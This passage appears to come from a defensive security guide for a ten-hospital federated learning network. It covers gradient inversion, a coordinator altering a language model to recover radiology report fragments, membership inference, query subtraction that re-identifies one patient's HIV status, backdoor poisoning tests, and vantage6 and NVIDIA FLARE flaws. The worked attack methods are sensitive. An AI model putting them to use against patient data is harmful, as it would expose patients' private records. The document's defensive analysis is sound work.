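2. Remove the rules whose conditions fail. For two attackers in ten, Bulyan drops out. The trimmed mean must remove two values from each end, and Multi-Krum keeps three updates under the cautious condition or eight under the looser one.

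3. Decide how data size counts. Filter with equal weights, apply any data-size weights afterwards, and cap them.

4. Train with everyone honest, using each candidate rule and several random starting points. Report accuracy for each hospital and for groups such as children, and record how often the rule shrinks or drops each hospital's updates. If hospital 7 almost never counts, the rule is unsuitable, even if the overall average looks good.

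5. Train again without each hospital in turn. This shows how much the network would lose if it had to exclude that hospital.

6. Simulate attacks from each hospital, and from pairs if the plan allows for two. Include a reversed update, model replacement, a backdoor, a small shift within the normal range, and a slow push over all 50 rounds. Subtract the result of step 5 to find the damage from the attack itself.

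7. Set the limits for acceptable losses before looking at the results, including a limit for the worst-served hospital.

Testing each of the ten hospitals as the only attacker, with five attacks, takes 50 training runs per rule, plus ten runs that each leave out one hospital and at least one in which every hospital is honest. Testing all 45 pairs of attackers would add 225 runs. If that is too many runs, the planners can begin with the largest hospital, the most unusual one and a typical one, which reduces the single-attacker runs to 15. They should keep the poisoned test models away from the real checkpoints so that nobody releases one by mistake.

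The chosen settings are valid only for the network the planners tested. The planners should repeat at least steps 4 and 5 if two more children's hospitals join or hospital 2 replaces its scanners, because a different hospital may then become the outlier.

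## How patient data can leak through updates and models, and what limits it

An update depends on the X-rays used to compute it, so someone who has the update can sometimes reconstruct the images. The finished model also depends on those X-rays. Both therefore carry some of the records' content out of the hospital, even though the records stay there.

### Recovering an image from an update

The simplest case is a single neuron in a model's first layer and a single training image. The neuron multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias:

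$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixels, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the bias. Let $c$ be the amount by which the model's error $\ell$ changes when $z$ changes. By the chain rule, the gradients for the weights and the bias are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = c$$

The gradient for the weights is the image itself, multiplied by $c$. Dividing it by the gradient for the bias gives the image.

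Suppose the image has three pixels, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and $c$ is 0.4. The weight gradients are then 0.08, 0.36 and 0.20, and the bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the pixel values. After one training step, the update is the gradient times $-\eta$, and $\eta$ cancels in the division, so the coordinator can recover the image from the update alone.

With a second image in the batch, the division no longer recovers the first image exactly. If the second image's pixels are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 and its $c$ is 0.1, the gradients add up to 0.16, 0.37 and 0.23 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. The division now gives 0.32, 0.74 and 0.46, which is a blend of the two images, and larger batches blend more images.

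But the blending is often incomplete, because many neurons output zero for some images and then contribute no gradient for them. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the attacker can recover that image exactly from the neuron's gradient, then subtract its contribution from other neurons' gradients. Subtracting the first image's contribution from the blend above leaves 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03, which are divided by the remaining 0.1 to give the second image.

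Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, repeated this subtraction until it produced no more images. They attacked a small network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, observing without changing anything. With ImageNet photographs, they recovered 99.7% of a batch of 64 and 94.7% of a batch of 128, but only 17.5% of a batch of 256. With handwritten digits, they recovered 48.4% of a batch of 64 and 1.7% of a batch of 128. The attack recovered atypical images first because they activate neurons that few other images do. In a hospital, those might be the X-rays of unusual patients.

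The pneumonia model would be much harder to attack this way because each node takes 200 steps before it sends an update. That update combines gradients from 10,000 X-rays, calculated on 200 slightly different versions of the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested only updates from a single step. They left updates from several steps to future work, along with models whose first layer scans the image with small filters, as most image models do.

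In another attack, which does not depend on a particular kind of first layer, the attacker starts with random noise, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the noise until that gradient matches the real one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this attack under favourable conditions: one image per batch, one training step and a known label. Of five modern image models, only Swin-T yielded recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced even that almost to noise. They tested one target image per setting. They also warn that their conclusions do not cover common medical set-ups, whose small models and low-resolution images resemble the configurations they found vulnerable.

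Raggio and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on their MRI-to-CT model, with one image slice per batch instead of the usual eight. They recovered coarse anatomical shapes without identifiable detail. The recovered images had a similarity of at most 0.16 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

A coordinator that only observes updates poses the greatest risk to patient data when hospitals send an update after training on a single small batch. The ten hospitals avoid this by training on all their X-rays before sending anything.

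### When the coordinator changes the model

A dishonest coordinator can send the hospitals a model whose updates are easy to invert, because it chooses the model they train.

*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with six hospitals that trained a small language model on radiology reports and other clinical text. The coordinator inserted an extra layer that sorts text fragments into 1,000 bins. When a fragment has a bin to itself, the division shown above recovers it. Depending on the dataset and batch size, the attack recovered between 27% and 75% of fragments exactly. For discharge summaries, it recovered 65% to 70% with 64 fragments per batch and 27% to 29% with 256.

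These figures are an upper limit, because the simulated hospitals used no secure aggregation or differential privacy and did not inspect the model. The extra layer made the model 1.4% larger, so a hospital could have detected the layer by comparing the model's size with that of the approved version.

A size check does not catch manipulations that leave the number of parameters unchanged. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tested a coordinator that does this by mainly adjusting the biases in the first layer. With a batch of 350 small photographs, this raised recovery from 13% to 98.7%. Hospitals can compare the first model with an agreed file, but later models change legitimately, so to trust them hospitals need to know that each new model is the old one plus the true average of their updates.

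### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, requires no access to updates. A model's predictions are usually slightly more confident for records it was trained on than for new ones. An attacker who has a patient's X-ray can submit it to the released model and compare the confidence with that of a reference model trained without that X-ray.

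In June 2026, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published an audit in *Nature* that measured this risk for individual patients. They used seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, eye scans, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had seen any given record and about 100 had not. For each record they calculated

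$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ are the average and standard deviation of the confidence, on a logarithmic scale, among models that had seen the record. $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the same for the others, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC is the probability that a model that has seen the record is more confident about it than one that has not. Guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0.95 means that the two averages are about 2.3 standard deviations apart, if the spreads are equal. Each patient's score is the highest among that patient's records, because one match is enough.

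Across all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a small group of patients for whom it was highly successful, with near-perfect scores for some. A network that reports only the average could declare its model safe even though an attacker can be almost certain about these patients.

Larger models increased the number of such patients. On the skin photographs, no patient scored 0.95 or more with the smallest model. With three more capable models, the shares were 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The last two models have the same architecture but use images of 64 and 128 pixels a side, so the number of parameters cannot explain the increase between them. Knolle and colleagues counted each image as a patient because this dataset has no patient identifiers.

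Groups with few records in the training data often faced more risk. Among the most vulnerable 1% of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common than in the whole dataset, and Black patients were 31% more common. Among the most vulnerable mammograms, suspicious tumour findings were almost 13 times as common as expected, although the models were trained to predict only breast density, without tumour labels.

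The harm from revealing that a patient's data was used to train a model depends on which patients the model was trained on. For the pneumonia model, it reveals that someone had a chest X-ray at one of ten hospitals, while for a model trained only on cancer patients, it reveals a cancer diagnosis. The attack is limited because the attacker must already have some of the patient's data, but age, sex, complaints and vital signs were enough for some emergency patients.

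The attack also requires few resources. Knolle and colleagues used one ready-made reference model to attack two public chest X-ray models, and reached overall AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so some of that success may reflect differences between hospitals rather than between patients.

Federated training provides no protection here, because the attack works on the finished model. Memorised records may also cause harm without an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's old records shifts the model's predictions on that patient's later records, including when the patient's health has changed. This could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

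The coordinator can run stronger membership inference attacks because it sees each hospital's update. In the MRI-to-CT experiment, Raggio and colleagues calculated the gradient that a candidate patient's scans would produce and compared its direction with each centre's update. An unusually close match with one centre suggested that the patient's scans were in that centre's training data. The attack's AUC was 0.92 to 0.99 across the four centres. However, the attacker had the original scans, and some of the success may come from recognising a centre's scanner rather than the patient's scans.

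Secure aggregation reduced the AUCs to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 without a noticeable loss of image quality. Raggio and colleagues describe these values as near random, which is fair for the last three. At the first centre, an attacker who reversed every guess would get an AUC of 0.77, though this may be chance because the centre had only 15 patients.

### Secure aggregation with cancelling masks

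Suppose three hospitals want the coordinator to learn only the sum of their updates for one parameter. The updates are 4, 7 and −2. Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital in the pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

| | Update | Mask shared by A and B (15) | Mask shared by A and C (6) | Mask shared by B and C (11) | Sent |
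|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 4 | +15 | +6 | | 25 |
| Hospital B | 7 | −15 | | +11 | 3 |
| Hospital C | −2 | | −6 | −11 | −19 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The coordinator sees 25, 3 and −19, which add up to 9. Real protocols let numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as on a clock, so that a masked number reveals nothing about the original. Each pair of hospitals needs only one short secret, from which software generates a mask for every parameter, so ten hospitals need 45 secrets.

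If hospital C goes offline after the others have sent their numbers, the coordinator gets 28 instead of 11, because C's masks no longer cancel. Practical protocols therefore give the other hospitals pieces of C's secret, so that enough of them working together can remove the leftover masks.

Masking also lets a second institution check the coordinator's arithmetic by adding up the masked numbers and comparing its total with the coordinator's, without seeing any individual update.

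Masking updates gives weak protection in very small networks. In Sweden, two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy authority concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's data, and the project went no further, according to Valadi and colleagues. Masks could not have hidden either provider's update from the other, because each could subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's.

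Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a dishonest coordinator can learn one hospital's update without breaking the masks. To isolate hospital 3, the coordinator sends it the real model and sends the other nine a model whose neurons all output zero. Those nine compute updates of zero, so when the masks cancel, the sum is hospital 3's update.

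The nine hospitals would notice that their training had no effect. A subtler version of the attack disables only a few of their parameters, such as two out of millions. At hospital 3, the coordinator sets those parameters so that they change only if a chosen record is in the batch. In tests on photographs, this was about 99% accurate at detecting whether the record was in a batch of up to 128.

Both versions fail if every hospital has the same model. The fingerprint comparison from the threat model would reveal a difference, provided the hospitals sign their fingerprints so that the coordinator cannot alter them when relaying them. The hospitals can instead generate their masks from both the shared secret and the model they received. Then, if two honest hospitals have different models, their masks don't cancel and the coordinator gets a meaningless number. Neither fix stops a coordinator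 from sending the same harmful model to every hospital.

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a coordinator could also invent participants. If the coordinator told hospital 3 that nine fake hospitals were taking part, it would know all their masks. Hospitals can prevent this by fixing the list of members and their cryptographic keys in advance.

### Differential privacy and its cost

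Secure aggregation leaves the released model unchanged, so it does nothing against the attack by Knolle and colleagues. Differential privacy does. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ only in one patient. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Including the patient's data can thus make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. The table ignores $\delta$ and assumes the attacker initially believes there is a 50% chance that a patient's data were in the training set.

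| Epsilon | Largest factor | Attacker's greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Real attacks usually achieve less than these limits. An epsilon of 8 can still help in practice, but the guarantee itself provides almost no assurance about a single patient.

A node that trains with differential privacy changes each step as follows:

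1. It calculates a separate gradient for each X-ray in the batch.
2. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit.
3. It adds the gradients up and adds random noise to every parameter.
4. It divides by the batch size and takes the step.

Every step uses up some privacy, so the software has to add up the loss over all 10,000 steps in 50 rounds.

The second step determines whether the guarantee applies to each X-ray or to each patient. If the node limits the influence of each X-ray separately, a patient with three X-rays has three times the influence of a patient with one, and an epsilon of 1 per X-ray becomes about 3 for that patient. Knolle and colleagues found that differential privacy generally reduced the risk for patients, but at an epsilon of 1 some patients with several records were more exposed than the limit for a single record allowed. A plan should therefore state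 epsilon per patient.

Accuracy suffers because the noise is large. Suppose each gradient's length is limited to 1, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 1, and the model has a million parameters. The noise then has a length of about 1,000, while the sum of 50 gradients has a length of at most 50. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions. But an X-ray has little effect if its gradient points in a direction that no others share, so accuracy falls most for rare kinds of patients.

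Knolle and colleagues are optimistic about the loss of accuracy, citing work in which strong privacy guarantees barely reduced it, but they consider a trade-off between privacy and accuracy inevitable for rare diseases. Raggio and colleagues did not test differential privacy on their MRI-to-CT model, which must produce accurate values for calculating radiation doses. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, advise researchers to report both epsilon and the loss of accuracy instead of assuming that the noise is harmless. The ten hospitals can measure the loss by training once with noise and once without, then comparing the two models' accuracy, with a separate comparison for children.

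The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the coordinator adds it to the average, patient data is protected from users of the model, but the coordinator still sees the updates without noise. If each hospital adds all the noise it needs, its data is protected from the coordinator too, but the model is less accurate. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add only part of the noise. For a total standard deviation of 1, each of the ten hospitals adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. However, if the coordinator isolates hospital 3's update by sending the hospitals different models, only hospital 3's own noise protects it.

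Suppliers may promise that their software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help buyers judge such claims.

### Encryption and trusted hardware

Ordinary encryption protects an update on its way to the coordinator, which then decrypts it. Homomorphic encryption lets the coordinator add up encrypted updates without decrypting them, but someone must hold the key to decrypt the result. If every hospital has the full key, a dishonest hospital working with the coordinator can read everyone's updates, so splitting the key among several hospitals is safer. Wei and colleagues name computing time as the main drawback of homomorphic encryption, especially for large models and frequent rounds.

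An enclave, the sealed part of a processor described in the threat model, can decrypt the updates, combine them and release only the new model. Before sending anything, each hospital checks a signed report from the processor that identifies the program inside the enclave. The hospitals must still trust the chip maker and the program, and they must trust that nobody can infer the enclave's contents from outside, for example from timing or power use.

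The table shows whom each defence protects against.

| Defence | Curious coordinator | Dishonest coordinator | Users of the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | No | No | No |
| Secure aggregation | Yes | Only if hospitals verify the model and the list of members | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes, if it lacks the key | Only with the same checks | No |
| Enclave at the coordinator | Yes | Yes, if the hardware and program are sound | No |
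| Noise added by the coordinator | No | No | Yes |
| Full noise added by each hospital | Yes, up to epsilon | Yes, up to epsilon | Yes |

None of these defences stops an authorised user from copying records directly through a submitted job.

### Hiding updates or checking them

The defences against poisoning depend on checking individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In round 50 of the model replacement example, if the hospitals mask their updates, the coordinator sees only ten random-looking numbers and a sum of 0.309. It may notice that the sum is far above the usual 0.01, but it cannot tell which hospital is responsible or remove that update. A smaller shift would not stand out in the sum.

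Raggio and colleagues call secure aggregation and the median complementary defences, but they tested the two separately, and a network cannot use both in their standard forms. The planners have four main ways to deal with this conflict.

The hospitals could keep the masks, and each could send a cryptographic proof that its masked update is no larger than an agreed limit. The proof reveals nothing else about the update. This gives the same protection as a size cap, which stops model replacement in a single round but did not reduce backdoors in the FLPoison benchmark. Each proof must cover every model parameter, and the MRI-to-CT model has about 27 million. Ten hospitals would need 500 proofs over 50 rounds.

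Aggregation in small groups reveals a little more. If the ten hospitals form five pairs and use masks within each pair, the coordinator gets five sums to compare. The median can then withstand two bad pairs, and Krum can withstand one. With groups of three, three and four, the median can withstand one bad group, but Krum can't withstand any. With two groups of five, the coordinator can't tell which group is wrong. Excluding a bad pair also excludes an honest hospital. If one hospital in a pair works with the coordinator, the two can read its partner's update.

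When hospitals' updates are summed in pairs, the pairs should stay the same in every round. If the coordinator sees the sum for hospitals 1 and 2 in one round, 1 and 3 in the next, and 2 and 3 in a third, it can add the first two sums and subtract the third to get twice hospital 1's update. The result is only approximate, since updates change between rounds, but it still reveals much of what the pairing was meant to hide.

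With an enclave, the coordinator can run Multi-Krum or any other automatic rule on the unmasked updates without its staff seeing them. Ten updates of 27 million parameters take up about one gigabyte, so size is not a serious obstacle. Suitable processors and an independent review of the program are larger costs. Staff can examine a suspicious update only if the program allows its release, and the hospitals should agree on that condition beforehand.

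The simplest choice is to let the coordinator see the updates. This allows every check, including review by a person, and adds no computation. However, it puts privacy at risk. In the MRI-to-CT experiment, the coordinator could recognise patients' scans with an AUC above 0.9. Adding noise to the updates at the hospitals would reduce that risk, but it would also make small malicious shifts harder to spot.

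| Option | What the members must trust | Possible checks | Main cost for ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks with proofs | The proof system | Size cap only | 500 large proofs |
| Masks within five pairs | That no hospital colludes with the coordinator | Median or Krum on five sums | Loses an honest hospital with each bad one |
| Enclave | Chip maker and program | Any automatic rule | Hardware and code review |
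| Visible updates | The coordinator's staff and security | Any rule, and human review | Exposes membership to the coordinator |

The first two options also require every hospital to verify that it received the same model as the others.

For the pneumonia model, letting the coordinator see the updates is defensible if it is independent and deletes them after a set period. The coordinator would mainly learn that someone whose X-ray it already has was a patient at a particular hospital, whereas an undetected backdoor could lead to missed pneumonia at all ten hospitals. If membership reveals a diagnosis, as in a cancer network, or if the coordinator has a commercial interest in the data, an enclave is the better choice, provided the hospitals trust its manufacturer. All four options leave the released model open to membership inference, so the hospitals still have to decide on differential privacy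 or strict limits on who may query it.

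## Misuse by authorised users and flaws in the platform software

A researcher with a valid account can reach patient data without poisoning a model or reconstructing images from updates. The platform runs researchers' code next to hospitals' records, so a harmful job can reach those records the same way a useful one does.

### How a job reaches a hospital's records

Suppose a researcher at hospital 3 wants to count pneumonia cases by age at all ten hospitals. On NVIDIA FLARE, or on vantage6, an open-source platform that several medical projects use, the job takes roughly this route:

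1. An administrator gives the researcher an account or a certificate, a file that proves the holder's identity.
2. The researcher sends the job to the coordinator. The job either contains code or names a container image, which is a package with a program and everything it needs to run.
3. The coordinator checks whether this person may submit jobs, and stores the job.
4. Each node learns of the job through a connection that the node itself opened, and checks it against the hospital's own rules.
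5. The node fetches the code, starts it and connects it to the local records.
6. The output goes back to the coordinator, where the researcher collects it.

Hours or days can pass between steps 3 and 4. According to NVIDIA's *Identity Security*, FLARE postpones the hospitals' checks until the job is about to run, because some nodes may be offline when the researcher submits it. By then the researcher may have logged off, or the ethics approval may have expired.

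Often nobody reviews the job in step 4. *Making head and neck cancer clinical data Findable-Accessible-Interoperable-Reusable to support multi-institutional collaboration* describes a network whose nodes automatically fetch the code once a researcher with valid credentials requests a run. The hospital then relies on a rule written in advance for protection.

Platforms differ in how they restrict what users can run. DataSHIELD, which many European health studies use for statistics, accepts only commands from a fixed set of functions. A vantage6 node can hold a list of permitted images. FLARE's rules mostly concern who submits a job. A hospital can accept jobs from certain roles, people or organisations, and can separately decide who may supply custom code. On OpenMined's platform, the data owner must review and approve all code before it runs, according to OpenMined's *Data Owner*.

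### What a user with valid access could do

A job can copy records into its output. Each update of the MRI-to-CT model is a list of about 27 million numbers, and an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of one million, so one update has room for about 27 X-rays. The coordinator would still receive a list of the expected length. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) showed that a malicious server can reconstruct the training data by altering the training code. Even an honest researcher may submit a harmful job, because the harmful code can be in a popular software library that developers install without reviewing.

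A user can also combine queries that look harmless separately. Suppose hospital 7 refuses to release any count below 10. A researcher knows that a neighbour was the only 47-year-old woman who had a chest X-ray there in March, and asks two questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many patients X-rayed in March have HIV? | 12 |
| How many patients X-rayed in March, leaving out women aged 47, have HIV? | 11 |

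Both answers are above the minimum, but 12 − 11 = 1, so the neighbour has HIV. If the second answer had been 12, the researcher would know that she does not have it. Averages can also reveal how long she stayed in hospital. If the average stay was 6 days for the 12 patients and 5 days for the 11, the neighbour stayed for 12 × 6 − 11 × 5 = 17 days.

The same subtraction works over time. If one patient joins the database between Monday and Tuesday, a user can isolate that patient by asking the same question on both days and subtracting one answer from the other. This is a good reason to run jobs on a fixed copy of the records, as *DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

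Longer series of queries can recover whole columns of data. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, combined ordinary summary functions in DataSHIELD to reconstruct the body mass index of 250 synthetic patients almost exactly. Each function had passed DataSHIELD's privacy checks. Adding random noise to the answers only delayed the attack, because a user can repeat the queries and average the results. Averaging 100 repetitions reduces the noise about tenfold.

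Use for an unapproved purpose is harder to define in software. A researcher with approval to study pneumonia could use the same X-rays to predict which patients will be expensive to insure. The code might leak nothing about any individual and pass every technical check. A vantage6 request includes the intended use of the data, according to *FAIR Data Cube, a FAIR data infrastructure for integrated multi-omics data analysis*, but this is only the researcher's statement. NVIDIA's *Security FAQ* says that collaborators usually have no specific data use agreement because the data never leave the institution. This is poor guidance for hospitals, which will struggle to show that a job went beyond the permitted purposes if they never wrote those purposes down.

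A hospital could take the shared model without contributing to it. If hospital 7 sends only zeros and the other nine would each raise a parameter by 0.02, the average change is 0.018 instead of 0.02. The model learns 10% more slowly, and probably nobody notices. The planners' test runs, which leave out one hospital at a time, would not prove that a hospital is contributing nothing, because an honest hospital with ordinary patients may also add little.

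Any member can copy the model from its node and sell it, as can anyone allowed to download it from the coordinator. A buyer could then try membership inference with unlimited queries. In FLARE, only the server controls who can download a finished job. NVIDIA's sample policy for a hospital includes a rule on downloads, but the same document states that hospitals' rules for such commands have no effect. A hospital that copies the sample could wrongly believe that it controls downloads.

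### What the known software flaws have in common

The flaws below come from public vulnerability records, in which each flaw has a CVE number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. Both platforms publish their flaws, which makes them easier to judge than a platform with an empty record, since an empty record may only mean that nobody has looked for flaws.

| Flaw | Severity | Assumption that failed | What an attacker needs |
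|---|---|---|---|
| vantage6, November 2023 (CVE-2023-47631) | 7.2 | A task that names a parent task needs no check | Control of the coordinator's server |
| vantage6, June 2026 (CVE-2026-54533) | 5.3 | Jobs on one node cannot reach each other's files | A harmful job that the node accepts |
| vantage6, August 2026 (CVE-2026-73652) | 7.1 | The code under review is the code that its developer submitted | A developer's account |
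| NVIDIA FLARE dashboard, April 2026 (CVE-2026-24178) | 9.8 | A user can reach only the records that belong to that user | Access to the dashboard over the network |
| NVIDIA FLARE messages, April 2026 (CVE-2026-24186) | 8.8 | Messages from a logged-in participant are safe to unpack | An ordinary account |

In vantage6, a task can start subtasks, each of which names its parent. Nodes checked ordinary tasks against the hospital's list of permitted container images but skipped this check for any task that named a parent. The server supplied the parent information, so anyone who controlled the server could bypass the list. According to *CVE-2023-47631 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, version 4.1.2 fixed the flaw and no workaround existed. Neither this record nor the developers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-vc3v-ppc7-v486* (2023), mentions any exploitation.

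The list of permitted images was supposed to protect hospitals from this kind of server. *Applying federated learning to combat food fraud in food supply chains*, a study that used vantage6 2.3.4, stated that the restriction keeps data secure even if someone compromises the server, but that version is among those affected by the flaw. Planners for the ten hospitals could have made the same claim in good faith, and reading vantage6's general description would not have corrected it. Sending the node tasks that it ought to refuse, in each form that a task can take, would have revealed the error.

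The June 2026 flaw let a malicious algorithm access the input and output files of other algorithms on the same node. At hospital 7, a job approved only to count records might have accessed the pneumonia training files. GCVE's *GHSA-X9F6-9RVM-MMRG* (2026) shows that the patch entry still read "Todo" when the developers published the advisory on 5 June. By 17 June, the official record listed version 5.0.0 as the fix. In the meantime, hospitals could only restrict which containers ran on their nodes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54533* (2026) lists no exploitation as of 18 June.

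The severity score of 5.3 may be too low. The calculation in GitLab's *GHSA-x9f6-9rvm-mmrg* (2026) assumes no loss of confidentiality, although the flaw concerns access to other jobs' files. In a hospital, those files may contain patient data. Planners who set deadlines by score alone would have made this flaw one of their lowest priorities.

In August, a third vantage6 flaw undermined the approval process. The platform has a store where developers submit algorithms for review. During the review, one developer could edit another's entry and point it to a different image, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73652* (2026). Reviewers and nodes would then trust code that the original developer never submitted. The flaw affected version 5.0.2 and earlier, so hospitals that had upgraded to 5.0.0 because of the June flaw were still affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73652* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity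 institute, listed no fixed version at the time and did not mention exploitation.

The two FLARE flaws became public on 28 April 2026. One was in the dashboard, a website where users and hospitals register and download their credentials. An attacker without an account could bypass the dashboard's authorisation by changing an identifier in a request, because the dashboard did not properly check whether the sender was entitled to what the identifier referred to. This was the most serious of the five flaws, because the dashboard issues the identities that all the other checks rely on. A network that never ran the dashboard, and instead created credentials with a command-line tool and sent them by hand, was not exposed to this flaw.

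The second FLARE flaw was in FOBS, the component that turns received messages back into data the program can use. Such a component is dangerous if a message can make it run code. NVIDIA had introduced FOBS to replace an older Python tool that users considered unsafe for the same general reason. The replacement was sensible, but the platform still depended on the new code being safe. Exploiting the flaw required an ordinary account, which an intruder at hospital 7 would have had.

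Version 2.7.2 fixed both flaws, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) confirms the fix for the dashboard. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) and *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) include an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists no exploitation of either flaw as of 29 April. That was one day after publication, so the assessment is little evidence of whether the flaws were exploited later at networks that were slow to upgrade.

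In four of the five cases, the software accepted a claim from the party it was supposed to check: a server's claim that a task had a parent, a developer's edit, a visitor's identifier, or a participant's message. FLARE's documentation describes a related design choice. A hospital can add its own authorisation check as a plug-in, but FLARE allows the operation if the plug-in returns no result. FLARE's built-in policy, by contrast, refuses any operation that no rule permits. A hospital that writes a plug-in should therefore test what happens when the plug-in fails to load.

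### Approving jobs and fixing the code that runs

Requiring every hospital to approve each job is the only control that covers a job's purpose as well as its code. It also adds the most delay, because each job has to wait for the slowest hospital's decision. If each of the ten hospitals independently has an 80% chance of deciding within a week, the chance that all ten decide by then is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

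Hospitals can shorten the wait with standing rules, but these can block the joint work the network was set up for. Under NVIDIA's sample policy, a hospital accepts jobs from lead researchers anywhere but custom code only from its own researchers. If all ten hospitals adopted it, the researcher at hospital 3 could run custom code only there.

A better compromise is for one qualified team to review the code and for each hospital to decide whether to accept the result. This helps hospitals that have nobody who can read the code, which the Nordic-Baltic network reported as a problem, but a mistake by the team would affect all ten hospitals. Reviewers can also miss harmful code in a library, or a leak that looks like an ordinary calculation. Review is harder when code is written automatically. The AI agents that Fred Hutch is testing could produce new analyses far faster than ten hospitals can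 read them, so such agents should choose from approved functions unless a person reviews what they write.

Approval means little if the code can change afterwards, so the reviewers should sign a fingerprint of the exact image, and each hospital should keep its own list of permitted fingerprints on its node. A name such as "pneumonia-count, latest version" is not enough, because somebody can attach the same name to different code, which was the danger in the August flaw. According to Federated Analytics' *TRE Agent Security*, the UK's TRE Agent, which runs external researchers' analyses in protected research environments, ties each of its own images to a specific version of the source code.

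The node has to check the list for every task, including tasks that other tasks start. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list, and in MyDigiTwin, a Dutch medical project, that is the administrator of the node infrastructure. This is demanding work for a system administrator, because it includes checking that an algorithm adds the noise needed for differential privacy (MyDigiTwin's *Risks and Technical Debts*).

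A list of permitted code does not limit how people use that code. The two HIV counts could come from the same approved program with different settings. Corrections cause the delay because changing one line produces a new fingerprint, so a researcher who fixes a bug needs ten new approvals. Hospitals can agree to review small changes faster if the reviewers see a comparison with the previous version.

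### Isolation and blocked connections

Each job should run in its own container, with its own temporary files and access only to the records its approval covers. TRE Agent creates database credentials for a single analysis and revokes them when the analysis finishes or fails. If someone keeps the job running after that, it can no longer access the records.

Isolation limits what a job can reach but not what it does with the records it is allowed to read. Isolation also depends on the platform working properly, as the June flaw showed. If hospital 7 is especially worried, it can run jobs from different projects on separate machines, or run them one at a time and erase the temporary files after each one. Researchers would then wait longer for their jobs to run.

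Blocking outbound traffic stops a job from sending records to an outside server. Hospitals sometimes confuse this with keeping incoming ports closed. In vantage6, nodes request tasks from the server, so the hospital doesn't have to open any incoming ports, according to Health-RI, the Dutch health data organisation. That keeps outsiders from connecting to the node, but it doesn't stop a program on the node from connecting to the outside. The hospital's firewall should allow the node to reach only the coordinator and the store for approved images. The job itself needs no network access if the node collects its output.

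A harmful job can still put records in the output it sends to the coordinator, because that route has to stay open. Blocking other connections is a moderate inconvenience for researchers. Their code cannot download a missing library during a run, so they have to package everything in advance. If they forget a file, they have to build a new image and get it approved again.

### Minimum counts, output checks and query limits

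DataSHIELD has the most detailed public rules for outputs, and each hospital sets the thresholds for its own data. By default, the software blocks any table in which a cell represents only one or two people. Avraam and colleagues note that thresholds of 5 or 10 are the most common worldwide, but that a study of a rare disease may need a threshold of 1, which is no limit. Patients with rare diseases are therefore likely to get the weakest protection from this rule, even though they are the easiest to recognise.

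A minimum count blocks a direct query about one patient, but not the HIV subtraction, where both counts were above 10. DataSHIELD can also block the functions that let users create overlapping groups, but its default setting, called "banana", leaves these available. It blocks a different set of functions, including one that Huth and colleagues used. The stricter "non-permissive" setting blocks both sets. This greatly restricts researchers, who can then no longer define their own subgroups, and a data manager may have to prepare a separate dataset for women or for children.

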